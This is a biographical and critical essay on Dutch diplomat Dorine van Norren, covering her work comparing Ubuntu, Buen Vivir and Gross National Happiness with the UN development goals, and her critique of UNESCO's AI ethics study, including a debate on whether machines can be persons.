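# Dorine van Norren: Dutch diplomat and scholar of non-Western development philosophies

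## Studies, diplomatic postings and the advisory report that started her research, 1994 to 2013

Dorine van Norren is a Dutch diplomat and legal scholar who compares United Nations agreements with philosophies from Africa, Latin America and Asia. She has worked for the Netherlands Ministry of Foreign Affairs for thirty years and is now its strategic adviser for the Western Hemisphere. Since June 2026 she has also held a part-time chair at Leiden University. She works in official development policy and criticises its assumptions. She began this research after colleagues there rejected something she had written.

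Ubuntu, one of three bodies of thought that recur in van Norren's work, is a southern African philosophy in which a person becomes a person through relations with others. It is often translated as "I am because we are". In his foreword to her *Development as Service* (2025), Macharia Kamau, formerly Kenya's ambassador to the UN, describes it as recognising the humanity in other people and the sacredness of all living things.

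Buen Vivir, "living well", is an Andean and Amazonian idea of life in harmony with community and nature, and Ecuador has written it into its constitution. Supporters often link it to the rights of nature, the legal doctrine that rivers, forests or ecosystems have rights that people can defend in court.

Gross National Happiness, Bhutan's Buddhist-inspired policy framework, measures progress by inner balance, culture, nature and good governance as well as income. Van Norren explained in a 2026 Leiden University interview, *Dorine van Norren appointed Professor by Special Appointment at LUC The Hague*, that Buddhists use "happiness" to mean a balance that lasts even when everything goes against you.

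The UN texts in question are the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs) and the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) that replaced them. The MDGs were eight goals for 2000 to 2015, on poverty and hunger, primary schooling, gender equality, child mortality, maternal health, infectious disease, the environment and a "global partnership" on aid, trade and debt. UN officials drew them up with staff of the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, without negotiation among member states. UN member states negotiated the 17 SDGs over three and a half years, by Kamau's count, and adopted them in 2015 with a deadline of 2030.

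### Cape Town, 1994

Van Norren studied law in Amsterdam and Cape Town, spent a year studying French in Lyon, and received a master's degree in international and Dutch law in 1995, according to her Leiden University curriculum vitae, *Dorine van Norren*. She was in South Africa as white minority rule ended.

The only source for what she learned there is her own later account, chiefly the preface to her 2025 book. Van Norren writes that she lived in an almost entirely black student residence, where people labelled her "white" and she became sharply aware of being the odd one out. On a visit to Guguletu, a township of Cape Town, she stopped at a house that doubled as a shop and asked what Ubuntu was. A group of young people gathered and each tried to explain it at length, including a man whom her friend had called a crook. She remembers their emotion best, and writes that no other subject she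 had raised in South Africa had stirred people in the same way.

Her other memory is of Nelson Mandela's inauguration as president. She had a front-row seat, which she calls inexplicable luck because she had never taken part in anti-apartheid activism. After the guests had gone, she sat briefly in Mandela's chair and wondered what message she would carry if she were a world leader. Some of her friends from the black consciousness movement thought him a traitor for being so conciliatory. She describes the experience as a debt that she began to repay only twenty years later, and in the 2026 interview she again concluded from her moment in the chair that she has to give something back.

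Van Norren wrote down these memories when she already knew where her career had led, and she draws a lesson from them. They explain well enough why Ubuntu matters to her, but they are weak evidence of what South Africans in general meant by the word in 1994. She conducted her systematic interviews much later.

### Colombo, Ankara and the North America desk

She began at the ministry on its Southern Africa desk (1996 to 1998), then served in Colombo, Sri Lanka, until 2001. There she met a Tibetan teacher in a massage centre and took instruction in Buddhism, "much against my will". She had not intended to study it, because she wanted a career and, she writes, conservative diplomats quietly frowned on such interests.

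From 2001 to 2005 she worked in Ankara. At first she covered Iraq from there, because the Netherlands had no diplomatic relations with Baghdad. She could not enter the country, and the Turkish authorities did not let diplomats cross the border into the semi-autonomous Kurdish area. Her work on Iraq ended after two years, with the American invasion of 2003 and the return of official relations. She then worked on Turkey, and was still publishing on it in 2011 and 2012, with articles on Erdogan's modernisation of the state and on the Armenian question.

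From 2005 to 2009, Van Norren worked on the North America desk. She mainly followed American foreign policy; the domestic matters on which the Dutch spoke up were Guantanamo Bay and the death penalty. She also helped prepare the commemoration of 400 years of relations between the Netherlands and New York, through which she first came across Native American thought, at a documentary festival in Amsterdam. In her own time, she made her first trip to Peru.

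In her account of these years, van Norren repeatedly complains that diplomats had to discard what little wisdom they had gathered about a place because the next posting was always on another continent. By 2009 she had lived closely with Ubuntu and Buddhism but had no professional use for either.

### The advisory council and the report on the MDGs

Van Norren moved to the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV), where she served from 2009 to 2013 as executive secretary for its development committee. *About the AIV* describes the council as an independent body that advises the Dutch government and parliament on foreign policy, on request and on its own initiative. Its main fields are European cooperation, human rights, development cooperation and security. A secretary prepares reports but does not sit on the council, so others could reject text she proposed.

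On 18 November 2010 Ben Knapen, the minister for European affairs and international cooperation, asked the council for advice on what should follow the MDGs. He wanted an account of their strengths and weaknesses and the outline of a new approach, both considered from the perspective of developing countries as well as donors. A joint committee under Rolph van der Hoeven, with members from the council's development and human rights committees, took on the task, and Van Norren was its secretary.

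Van Norren suggested that the report include the perspectives of Africans, Asians and indigenous Americans on what a new development agenda should be. In hindsight she calls the suggestion "enthusiastically naïve". It met with "fierce rebuttal" on the grounds that cultural relativism, or even the risk of it, had no place in debates on human rights, and her text on other worldviews did not go into the report. She found this hard to reconcile with the council's own talk of participation, non-discrimination and accountability. She decided to research the Global South's view of the MDGs herself, and the work grew into a doctorate at Tilburg University.

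The only account of the quarrel is van Norren's own. The preface to her book does not name the people who objected or reproduce the text they rejected, so readers cannot judge its quality. She gave a milder version in 2026, telling Leiden University that "we" felt an important component was missing, so perhaps some colleagues agreed with her. Relations certainly survived, since the book thanks van der Hoeven, and thanks two others at the council for giving her the space to continue her research. She also notes that the council allowed her to publish material she had developed there, which became three of the book's chapters. Willem van Genugten, the council's vice-chair in 2011, later supervised her doctorate.

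*The Post-2015 Development Agenda* (2011), the report published by the Advisory Council on International Affairs, confirms the omission but not the reason for it. The words Ubuntu, Buen Vivir and Bhutan do not appear in the body of the text.

The council recommended a thorough redesign of the goals. It found their record mixed. Access to safe drinking water was ahead of schedule, but the number of hungry people had risen to a billion, and most of the fall in poverty had taken place in China and, to a lesser extent, India, where it had begun before the goals existed. The council also cited the economists Sakiko Fukuda-Parr and Joshua Greenstein, who had calculated that only five of the 24 indicators with enough data had improved faster after 2000 than before in more than half of the countries concerned.

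One of the main faults, in the council's view, was that donors had driven the whole process. It still advised against abolishing the goals, partly because the rich countries, which had accepted few measurable duties, would then get off too lightly. It proposed instead:

- an international commission to prepare the next agenda through broad consultation, preferably with a prominent person from an emerging country in the lead;
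- progress checks every five to ten years in place of a new deadline;
- four or five clusters of goals made from the existing eight, plus two or three new ones on matters such as peace and security or effective government;
- a firmer basis in the "capabilities approach" of the economist Amartya Sen, who defines development as the growth of people's freedoms: political, economic and social freedoms, openness in government, and protection from insecurity;
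- the principles of non-discrimination, participation and accountability in every part of the system, with explicit references to existing human rights treaties.

The council came close to van Norren's concern in a few places. It noted that indigenous peoples make up 5% of the world's population but 15% of its poorest people, and that they were invisible in the MDGs for lack of data. It wanted statistics broken down by group to make them visible, and reported a UN forum's call for respect for their culture and "world view". It also asked for "ample scope for different development models". On measuring happiness, it relied on a commission led by Sen and the economist Joseph Stiglitz and mentioned that China keeps happiness statistics, but it did not mention Bhutan, whose government had made happiness the aim of its policy.

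So the council wanted people from developing countries to take part and let them decide what to contribute. This was defensible, since a Dutch council explaining African philosophy to a Dutch minister might have looked like one more donor speaking for others, and the council said it was reluctant to propose an all-embracing blueprint. But it had already chosen a theory of progress, Sen's. Sen is Indian, so the council cannot quite be accused of listening only to Westerners, yet his approach measures development by the freedoms of individuals, whereas Ubuntu starts from the relations between them. A reader in Pretoria or Quito could fairly have asked why the council treated Sen's approach as theory and Ubuntu as culture.

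Lack of space may also have played a part. The Broker's *Short guide to the AIV report*, a summary on a Dutch website about development, welcomed the council's attention to wellbeing, sustainability and equality as a serious counterweight to policies aimed mainly at growth. It was more critical of the later chapters, where the council added human rights, "global public goods" (things such as a stable climate, from which nobody can be shut out) and the shared management of common resources, without making clear how all of this fitted together. Adding three more philosophies would not have made that clearer, though van Norren recalls that the objection was about principle, not length.

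### The charge of cultural relativism

Cultural relativism is the view that moral standards are valid only within the culture that holds them. Human rights lawyers have a strong reason to resist it, because rights exist in large part to protect people against their own governments and communities. If rights depend on culture, somebody has to declare what the culture requires, and a minister or a village elder is more likely to do that than a dissident or a girl who wants to stay at school.

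Governments do use the argument in this way. *Universality of human rights and respect for the cultures of peoples* (2022), a non-governmental organisation's paper on the UN Human Rights Council, describes member states that violate rights, plead respect for their culture when challenged, and support one another when accused. Karima Bennoune, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on cultural rights, warned in 2018 of people who use culture "as a weapon against rights", in the words of a summary of her report *Universality, cultural diversity and cultural rights*.

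The hardest evidence for van Norren to answer comes from Asia. In 1993, shortly before Asian governments met in Bangkok to agree a regional position on human rights, 110 non-governmental organisations from Asia and the Pacific held their own conference there. According to the Australian parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade, the organisations took a stronger line on universality than the governments did and did not regard human rights advocacy as an intrusion on national sovereignty. There were therefore two Asian perspectives on human rights that year, and the official one would have offered less protection.

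In the report that van Norren was helping to prepare, the AIV recounts that gender equality was dropped from a draft of the Millennium Declaration, the UN statement behind the MDGs, because the Vatican and conservative Islamic governments had joined forces against it. Such pressure also came from the North when the American president later kept reproductive health off the list of goals. The council had already dealt with this subject in its fourth report, *Universality of Human Rights and Cultural Diversity* (1998), eleven years before van Norren arrived.

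Ubuntu holds that people become persons through others, which raises the question of what protects someone whom the others reject.

All this is a strong reason not to excuse a government from respecting a human right on grounds of culture. But Van Norren, by her own description, had proposed that African, Asian and indigenous ideas should help shape a list of development goals. Such a list takes no rights away from anyone, and the MDGs had omitted human rights altogether. Defending universal rights doesn't require silence about culture either. Bennoune argues that people must defend those rights against those who misuse culture and defend cultural rights at the same time. The council had already compromised on rights itself, writing that goals framed as rights would be preferable in a more ideal world but advising against them as politically unfeasible. After making that concession to reluctant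 governments, it had a weak case for treating a discussion of Ubuntu as the greater danger.

The objection does leave van Norren with a burden of proof, because anyone who brings Ubuntu or Buen Vivir into a UN text has to say whose version it is, who speaks for it, and what it allows a community to demand of its members. A few paragraphs in an advisory report could hardly have settled these questions. She had already begun working on them at greater length when she left the council in 2013 for the ministry's European integration desk.

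## The Tilburg doctorate on Happiness, Ubuntu and Buen Vivir, 2012 to 2017

On 18 December 2017, van Norren received a Doctor of Laws degree from Tilburg University for her thesis, *Development as Service*. Leiden University lists the degree as a doctorate in law and development studies from both Tilburg and the University of Amsterdam. Willem van Genugten supervised the thesis with Joyeeta Gupta, who introduced her to much of the development theory and postcolonial legal scholarship behind its argument.

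According to van Norren, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs released her from regular duties for a year, granted her a further year of unpaid leave and sponsored the research because it might inform foreign policy. The research included a critique of the SDGs, and Anne Poorta, who negotiated the goals for the Netherlands in New York, shared what he knew of the talks.

Van Norren had started from the MDGs. In a 2012 article she took up the idea of global public goods, which the AIV had also used, and proposed that nobody *may* be excluded from them, since technology might one day allow somebody to fence off even sunlight or oxygen. She argued that the MDGs were such goods. In her first article on Ubuntu, published in 2014, she linked this rule against exclusion to the Ubuntu idea of mutual responsibility. At that point she called Ubuntu a complement to Western values and saw no need for it to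 replace them.

UN member states adopted the SDGs before she had finished her thesis, and she turned it into a study of the new goals. She asks whether the SDGs reflect non-Western values and, where they do not, whether governments could still incorporate those values when implementing the goals.

### Three philosophies in three countries

Van Norren studied Ubuntu in South Africa, Buen Vivir in Ecuador and Gross National Happiness in Bhutan. She examined each idea as a philosophy and looked at its use in law, court rulings, national policy and diplomacy, especially the SDG negotiations. She then compared the three with one another and with the SDGs.

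South Africa shows why she needed all four levels, because looking at only one could give a misleading picture of Ubuntu's role. In proverbs and philosophy, Ubuntu is an account of what a person is. In law, it has helped judges decide cases. The Constitutional Court cited it in 1995 when it abolished the death penalty, and Justice Albie Sachs, whom van Norren later met, cited it in 2004 in a judgment against evicting squatters. In policy, it became Batho Pele, "people first", a set of principles for how officials should treat the public. Van Norren and Seehawer (2025), in *The Future of Sustainable Development Goals and Culture*, report numerous problems with it, because public services remain poor. In diplomacy, South Africa used Ubuntu in the title of a 2011 foreign policy paper, but its negotiators did not specifically promote it in the SDG talks.

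Critical realism and Third World Approaches to International Law guided the comparison. Critical realism holds that the world exists independently of what people think about it, but that they know it only through concepts shaped by language, history and power. Third World Approaches to International Law is a movement of scholars who argue that international law grew up with colonial rule and still favours the states that wrote it. Van Norren drew on this movement and on postcolonial economics for a method of taking a standard concept apart, finding the assumption in it, and rebuilding it with material from another tradition. For example, lawyers normally ascribe dignity to individuals, but rebuilding the concept with Ubuntu makes dignity collective, so that each person's standing depends on everyone else's.

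Van Norren's critical realism is unusual. In the updated edition of the thesis, she writes of reality as a "social construction" and of a "celebration of subjectivity", which many critical realists would find excessive, since they hold that some things are true whatever anyone believes. She also rejects the idea that scholars can stand outside the reality they study, but aims to present the three worldviews as neutrally as possible. This is difficult when so much of the evidence comes from people the researcher has met and liked.

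Van Norren found many of her interviewees by luck. Nobody had answered her letters when she flew to Quito in 2015, she recalls in *Latin American Buen Vivir and Rights of Nature* (van Norren, 2025). Alberto Acosta, the economist who had presided over the assembly that drafted Ecuador's constitution, gave her a list of telephone numbers, and people offered to see her the same afternoon. Volunteers from her hostel interpreted until one interviewee complained of a "completely wrong translation" and agreed to speak English. Carlos Zorrilla, an environmental activist, scolded her for studying harmony with nature in a city and took her by bus to his lodge in the mountains.

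The court cases on the rights of nature were the hardest to get. After five weeks of promises, van Norren gave up and went to a jungle lodge for the weekend. The only other guest was Craig Kauffman, who kept a database of these cases.

For Bhutan she had a five-week visa and a travel grant from a Dutch foundation, and she was hosted by the Centre for Bhutan Studies, which developed the country's happiness index. She also interviewed people at UN organisations. Acosta mentions "dozens of interviews" in connection with the Ecuador volume. Most of the people she interviewed remain anonymous.

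These routes were biased, because embassies, a happiness institute and a leading theorist of Buen Vivir will mostly send a visitor to people who favour the idea. However, Acosta had stood for president against the incumbent, and van Norren thanks him for introducing her to critical voices. Her interviews are good evidence of what the ideas mean to people who hold them, but not of how many people do.

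### What she found missing from the goals

SDG 16 deals with peace, justice and institutions. Van Norren objects that it omits restorative justice, in which offenders, victims and their community try to repair the harm a crime has done. Her main example is South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which could grant amnesty to people who fully disclosed their political crimes under apartheid.

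Van Norren objects that the negotiators wrote of the "sustainable use" of natural resources, which values a forest for what people can take from it without exhausting it. Ecuador wanted Mother Earth and harmony with nature to be aims of the whole agenda, but it obtained only an allusion in the preamble and a few words in target 12.8, which is about informing people about sustainable lifestyles. Van Norren also sees a contradiction between the goals for land and water and the 7% growth rate in SDG 8. This is not her best example, because the figure applies only to the least developed countries, whose growth does far less to deplete the planet's resources than consumption in rich countries.

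Culture has no Sustainable Development Goal of its own. It appears in target 4.7, on education, which calls for appreciation of cultural diversity and of culture's contribution to sustainable development, and in target 11.4, on protecting the world's cultural and natural heritage. Kamau, the former Kenyan ambassador, had argued for including culture. He recalls that negotiators treated it as cutting across all the goals, and that UNESCO welcomed this as a breakthrough. But an issue shared by all the goals can easily end up with nobody in charge of it, and van Norren and Seehawer propose a separate culture goal after 2030.

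Van Norren questions even the SDG slogan "leave no one behind", asking who is in front and who is behind. Ramiro Ávila, a former judge of Ecuador's Constitutional Court who sat on her doctoral committee, highlights this question. The slogan presents development as a road on which rich countries have gone ahead and poor ones must catch up, and it ignores the possibility that the rich countries went the wrong way. In *African Ubuntu and Sustainable Development Goals* (2022), van Norren proposes replacing it with "life is mutual aid", a saying of the Akan people of West Africa that doesn't place anyone ahead.

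The same article reports that official African positions on the SDGs stressed industry and infrastructure and also overlooked restorative justice, which is awkward for her thesis. The African group of states was more concerned with 7% growth, industrialisation and innovation than with Ubuntu, so any lack of Ubuntu in the SDGs is partly due to African diplomats not asking for it. Bhutan had pressed for happiness as a ninth MDG and then as an aim above all the SDGs, but after a change of government it mostly asked only for mental health in SDG 3. Of her three countries, only Ecuador kept its philosophy at the centre of its demands.

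Van Norren and Seehawer answer that equality, inclusion and partnership, which the developing countries' bloc promoted, agree with Ubuntu. These values do agree with Ubuntu, but they agree equally well with Sen's ideas or Scandinavian social democracy. Their better example is procedural. Some governments had asked during the drafting how anyone was supposed to reach the goals, and South Africa was mainly responsible for securing the lettered sub-targets, which deal with means. Van Norren associates Ubuntu with this concern for process over distant results.

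In *The Sustainable Development Goals viewed through Gross National Happiness* (2020), she grants that the SDGs contain language from all three worldviews and that one may call the glass half full or half empty. But she still finds in them a strong Western "modernism", meaning faith in the individual, in growth and in the separation of people from nature. She writes that taking the three philosophies seriously might lead the UN to drop the word "development" and replace end results with processes. This goes well beyond the complement to Western values that she had proposed in 2014. It would also make it much harder to show that a government has failed, because there would be no goals to judge it against.

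Acosta thinks van Norren does not go far enough. In his foreword to her book on Buen Vivir, he writes that she sometimes seems "trapped in the dominant logics" when she tries to reconcile it with sustainable development. He sees Buen Vivir as a rejection of development as a goal, rather than a better way to achieve it. Van Norren's position is what one would expect of a diplomat, who has to look for wording that states might one day sign.

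### Freedom and service

Van Norren adapted her title from *Development as Freedom* (1999), in which Sen set out the approach that the AIV had recommended. She finds his account insufficient because it lacks reciprocity, interconnection and service, by which she means mutual aid. On a strict reading of Sen, a town has developed once its residents each have schooling, an income and a vote, even if they no longer look after one another or the river.

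In *'Development' Perspectives from the Global South* (2021), van Norren and Birgit Boogaard of Wageningen University propose service "in addition to" Sen's idea of freedom, to supply the collective dimension. They need that qualification because chiefs, husbands and governments have long demanded service. Sen's freedoms provide the right to refuse, and without that right a person's service is not freely given.

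The three philosophies also differ on whom one serves. In Ubuntu the community consists first of people, including the dead and those not yet born. Respect extends to the earth, where the ancestors dwell, and Boogaard and van Norren place African views between human-centred and nature-centred thought, with rural people closer to the second. In Buen Vivir humans are a small part of a community of life, to which mountains and animals belong on equal terms. Gross National Happiness begins in the individual mind, on the view that a person who has reached inner balance is better able to live in harmony with neighbours and care for the natural world. This starting point fits poorly with van Norren's criticism that the SDGs are individualist, and she lists individual versus collective agency among the differences between her three cases.

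Van Norren and Seehawer explain *tinkuy*, a Quechua concept, as the harmonising of opposites, much like yin and yang. Lalander, Silva Fortes and Lembke emphasise the confrontation in it, and write of the "floating character" of Buen Vivir where social justice is concerned. The record of the three countries suggests that a government can easily adopt and steer a floating concept.

| | Ubuntu in South Africa | Buen Vivir in Ecuador | Happiness in Bhutan |
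|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Named in the interim constitution; used in rulings on housing, welfare, family law and criminal justice | Principle of the 2008 constitution, which also grants nature rights that any citizen may defend | Guiding concept of the constitution, without binding force |
| Policy | Batho Pele principles for officials | National plans, chiefly under President Correa | Index of nine dimensions, with a survey every five years |
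| Shortfall | Poor public services | More oil extraction and mining since 2008 | High youth unemployment, emigration, dams that reduce biodiversity |

### Objections and replies

Critics have long said that Ubuntu romanticises the past. The Dutch anthropologist Wim van Binsbergen argued that academic philosophers had made a unified doctrine out of an idealised village life. Buen Vivir has faced the same charge, and its opponents mock its purer versions as "pachamamista", after Pachamama, the Andean Mother Earth.

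Van Norren and Seehawer reply that indigenous peoples exist and still live by these ideas, so denying their worldview means denying their existence. This goes too far, because one can doubt a professor's summary of what villagers believe without denying that the villagers exist. Boogaard and van Norren are more careful, and accept that African thought contains individualism and Western thought contains a sense of community, though the two differ in emphasis.

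Michael Eze, a philosopher whom van Norren thanks for commenting on her Ubuntu article, gives a stronger answer. He asks what Ubuntu can do now, whatever it may have been before colonial rule. By that standard, the South African judgments matter a good deal, because judges didn't have to believe in a precolonial golden age to write them.

The charge that states proclaim these values without practising them is harder to dismiss. New Security Beat, a website on environment and security, reports that a Chinese mining consortium forcibly displaced indigenous Shuar communities in the Ecuadorian Amazon and colluded with the government to get round social and environmental rules. According to the site, Buen Vivir failed to take hold because Ecuador relied on natural resources and on borrowing for mines. Van Norren does not dispute the gap between values and practice, but she replies that European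 countries cherished human rights while they practised slavery and colonialism, and that nobody concludes from this that human rights are worthless.

The comparison defends the ideals, but it is a weaker defence of them as guides to policy. Human rights became useful to people once they could take a government to court, and Ecuador's experience suggests the same. According to van Norren and Seehawer, its Constitutional Court has often corrected the government since 2018 on extraction in indigenous territories and species-rich areas. No court enforces the SDGs, so a line about Ubuntu or Mother Earth in their successor would depend on the kind of political goodwill that gave way to oil and copper extraction in Ecuador.

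Van Norren and Seehawer are least convincing on women's rights. They answer the charge that indigenous worldviews are paternalistic by saying that oppressive customs are not the worldview itself, and that African feminists are working to dismantle those customs. Both points are fair. But they also count truth commissions in Ubuntu's favour, and Ubuntu can't be judged by its results if good practices count for it and bad ones don't count against it. The AIV dispute left open the question of what protects someone whom the community rejects. The answer therefore still has to come from outside Ubuntu, and ordinary human rights are the obvious place to look.

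After her first article on Ubuntu, someone asked van Norren why she took it upon herself to communicate what Africans should communicate themselves. She replied that she had expected scholars of Africa to support her, but found that they dismissed Ubuntu as a matter for fairy tales and anthropologists. She added that these truths were perhaps so obvious to people in the Global South that they had long seen no need to spell them out.

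The second reply is inconsistent with her own bibliography. African philosophers and judges, among them Mogobe Ramose, Kwasi Wiredu and Yvonne Mokgoro, had been explaining Ubuntu and related ideas for years, and her work relies on them. They lacked an audience in ministries like hers, and a Dutch official could help with that. She recalls that a South African official, upset to hear how Western specialists scorned Ubuntu, asked what they thought it was, and she had to admit that they probably had few thoughts about it.

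The discomfort has persisted. Van Norren and Seehawer report that a participant at a 2023 conference of development scholars in Lisbon asked why the Global North, having colonised others, now wanted to decolonise them "and tell us what to think". Boogaard and van Norren acknowledge that their Western education affects which parts of the philosophies they select, and they say that lip service in future UN documents may be the greatest danger. Outsiders can guard against that danger by quoting and crediting African authors, but they cannot consent on those authors' behalf.

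### The Wheel of Values

In the epilogue to the updated thesis, Van Norren arranges eight dimensions of development and governance in a circle, pairs them with archetypes from Greek mythology, and looks for counterparts in Quechua festivals, Inca and Aztec myth, Buddhism and Ubuntu. She extends the scheme to world regions, UN organisations, academic disciplines and the chakras, which Indian traditions regard as centres of energy in the body. The scheme is speculative, and her findings on the SDGs do not depend on it. She has also turned the circle into artworks, which the African Studies Centre in Leiden and the Rathenau Institute in The Hague, among others, have exhibited.

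## UNESCO coordination and the paper on artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2023

From 2016 to 2020 van Norren coordinated the Netherlands' dealings with UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs had seconded her to the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science, and she completed her thesis during the secondment.

According to a 2017 profile on the Worldconnectors website, the job covered world heritage, heritage in war zones and under water, teaching about sustainability and citizenship, low literacy, the prevention of radicalisation and SDG 4, the goal on education. She also dealt with freedom of expression and journalism, and worked on reports about human rights treaties. The profile does not mention artificial intelligence, which UNESCO was then only beginning to take up.

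### How UNESCO arrived at its rules on AI

COMEST, UNESCO's World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, published a report on robots in 2017 and a preliminary study on the ethics of AI in February 2019. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher at the University of Twente, chaired the commission and the drafting of the AI study. Later in 2019, the member states decided that UNESCO should prepare a recommendation.

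UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, appointed 24 independent experts to draft the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. According to UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation*, dated 15 May 2020, she set up the group in March 2020, and it worked online until early May because of the pandemic. The Recommendation, which is not binding, followed in November 2021. It had the support of 193 states, according to Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell's *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026).

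There is no sign that van Norren drafted or negotiated this text. She had left the post the year before its adoption, and the acknowledgements in her later article mention only the coordinating role. In her working paper, she describes how far South Africa raised Ubuntu in the UNESCO discussions as "unknown", which she would presumably have known if she had attended them. Her contribution was a critique of the 2019 study.

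### From conference paper to article

Van Norren wrote *The ethics of AI and Ubuntu* for Africa Knows, an online conference that the African Studies Centre in Leiden held between December 2020 and February 2021 under the motto "It is time to decolonise minds". The conference programme and the University of Twente, which dates the paper to 2021, both list it under van Norren and Verbeek. Verbeek had chaired the study that the paper criticises.

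The draft, van Norren (2020), *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu*, lists her as the only author. It went online with two comments in Dutch still in the margin, beside the section on whether machines can replace people. One is a request for Verbeek's input, so he had perhaps not yet worked on that section. In the other, the commenter admits to not quite understanding what COMEST meant by freedom of will.

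Van Norren published the final version, *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective*, as sole author in the *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society* in December 2022. She describes the paper as exploratory because hardly anyone had written about AI and Ubuntu.

### The COMEST principles, one by one

As in her thesis, van Norren uses Ubuntu to assess a UN text presented as universal. She had some reason to expect a poor fit. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's 2019 survey of AI guidelines, which she cites, found that most came from Europe and North America. Of the eleven common values it identified, solidarity, the one closest to Ubuntu, appeared in the fewest documents.

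COMEST proposed twelve principles. Van Norren compares each with its nearest equivalents in European Union and OECD guidelines, and then with an Ubuntu counterpart. These five comparisons show where the method works best and where it works worst.

| Principle | COMEST's version | Van Norren's Ubuntu counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | AI should comply with international human rights standards | Human relations, including past and future generations |
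| Autonomy | Humans should keep control at all times | Autonomy of the group and the individual |
| Transparency | The data used to train AI should be transparent | Transparency towards the group |
| Democracy | Development and use should follow democratic principles | Participation and consensus-building |
| Good governance | Governments should report regularly on AI in policing, intelligence and security | Restorative justice and nation-building |

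She objects to the assumption that human rights automatically cover African ethics, since African thinkers relate rights to duties differently. But someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's software needs a claim against the bank, and "human relations" doesn't provide one. African institutions have combined human rights with African values. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, cites a 2021 resolution in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights asked states to consider African values in their AI rules and listed Ubuntu alongside freedom from racial discrimination.

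Her reading of COMEST's autonomy principle is partly unfair. She takes "human control" to mean control by individuals, but the principle only requires that people rather than machines stay in charge. She is right, though, that it leaves out who decides what an AI system is for. The principle could be met in a village where a human operator supervises every decision of a system that the village never wanted.

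Transparency means different things in the two columns. COMEST wants people to be able to see how the machine works, which is a check on companies. In van Norren's account of Ubuntu, people are open with other members of their group, even about medical matters. This demand on individuals could easily make surveillance worse.

She contrasts a Western view of democracy, which emphasizes elected representatives, with an African view, which emphasizes participation and consensus. But Michael Eze, whom she cites, subtitled his 2008 article "Against Consensus as a Regulative Ideal".

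The match is weakest on good governance. COMEST asked for something specific that citizens could check: regular reports on how the police and intelligence services use AI. Van Norren regards "good governance" as a largely Western term and points out that developing countries at first resisted SDG 16 on the rule of law. Restorative justice may be a fine aim, but replacing these reports with it would leave the public knowing less about what its police are doing.

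She is more persuasive where she questions COMEST's wording without replacing it. She asks whether "flourishing" refers to each individual or to society, and notes that "responsibility" covers developers' ethical conduct but not who benefits from AI or where the profits go.

Because companies and states may ignore non-binding rules, she also wants machines to learn ethics from examples, including examples of Ubuntu, and calls in the article for "intercultural deep learning algorithms". She takes the idea from a 2018 Pretoria dissertation by Mitchell-Ron Black, who acknowledges that training machines through their mistakes is difficult. The idea is also in tension with her warning that machine learning repeats past prejudices, because examples of village life will include the village's prejudices.

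### Can a machine be a person?

Transhumanists hope that technology will free people from the limits of their bodies. Van Norren thinks they take Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" to its extreme, because they treat intelligence as something that could exist without a body or other people. She replies that a machine does not live through other machines, sympathise with anyone or create meaning. In the working paper she writes that Ubuntu "definitely" denies that machines can replace humans, while in the article she writes more cautiously that Ubuntu "largely rejects transhumanism".

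C. S. Wareham, a philosopher at Utrecht University, had just argued that African thought could accept AI as a person. Van Norren read the 2020 version of the argument, which *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood* (Wareham 2023) reprints.

Wareham distinguishes two uses of the word "person". In African philosophy, being a person is often considered an achievement. President Kaunda of Zambia once called Margaret Thatcher "truly a person", which was high praise but puzzled his guests. The word can also refer to any being above the threshold for full moral status, which includes a right to life however badly the being behaves. Wareham asks only whether AI could cross that threshold.

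He relies on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who derived a test of personhood from sayings such as "a person is a person through other persons". To count as a person, a being must be able to take part in harmonious relationships by thinking of itself and others as "we", cooperating with them, and feeling good when they do well. Ordinary human beings must also be able to include it in their "we", sympathise with it, and help or harm it.

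Wareham considers the second condition fairly easy to meet, since people already treat robots as companions and feel for the androids in *Blade Runner*. The first is harder to meet, because a machine might only simulate sympathy. He replies that some future AI may be partly organic, and that wrongly denying a being moral status is worse than wrongly granting it. His example is that slavery did far more harm than the ancient Egyptians' reverence for cats. He adds that a mindless machine could not keep up the simulation in practice, because it would have to store more information than there are particles in the universe.

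That last argument works against a machine that looks up a stored reply for every possible conversation, but it is much weaker now that language models converse convincingly without such a store. Their fluency does not settle whether they feel anything. The moral argument still holds, though Wareham's conclusion is conditional. He does not claim that such an AI exists, or that Metz's account is the only or best African one.

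Van Norren answers that Wareham leaves out the metaphysical side of Ubuntu. AI lacks Ntu, the life force. A machine may be intelligent and may change a community, but a person also has feeling, intuition, a soul and the capacity to grow morally.

This argument presupposes that Ntu exists, that machines do not have it and that nothing can be a person without it. It has some force as an objection to Metz, because people who hold Ubuntu as a spiritual belief may well find that his version leaves out the essential part. It is much weaker as an argument about machines, because no behaviour by a machine could count for or against it, so it persuades only those who already believe in Ntu. The working paper also describes Ntu as "underlying all things" and connecting people to the earth, so it needs to explain why a machine made of the earth's metals would lack it. Van Norren otherwise relies heavily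 on Black, but she does not go as far as Black, who had entertained the idea of AI as a new Ntu.

Moral growth belongs mainly to personhood understood as an achievement, which Wareham was not writing about. Van Norren also does not say what people should do if they turn out to be wrong about a machine that can suffer.

### Profits, privacy and care

Van Norren makes a separate economic argument. Ubuntu puts the life of another person above wealth and sharing above competition, so she argues that the gains from AI should go to society as a whole. Otherwise, she warns, AI will put people out of work and concentrate power in the hands of its owners. She finds partial support in Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which entitles everyone to share in the benefits of science, although she calls human rights insufficient elsewhere in the paper.

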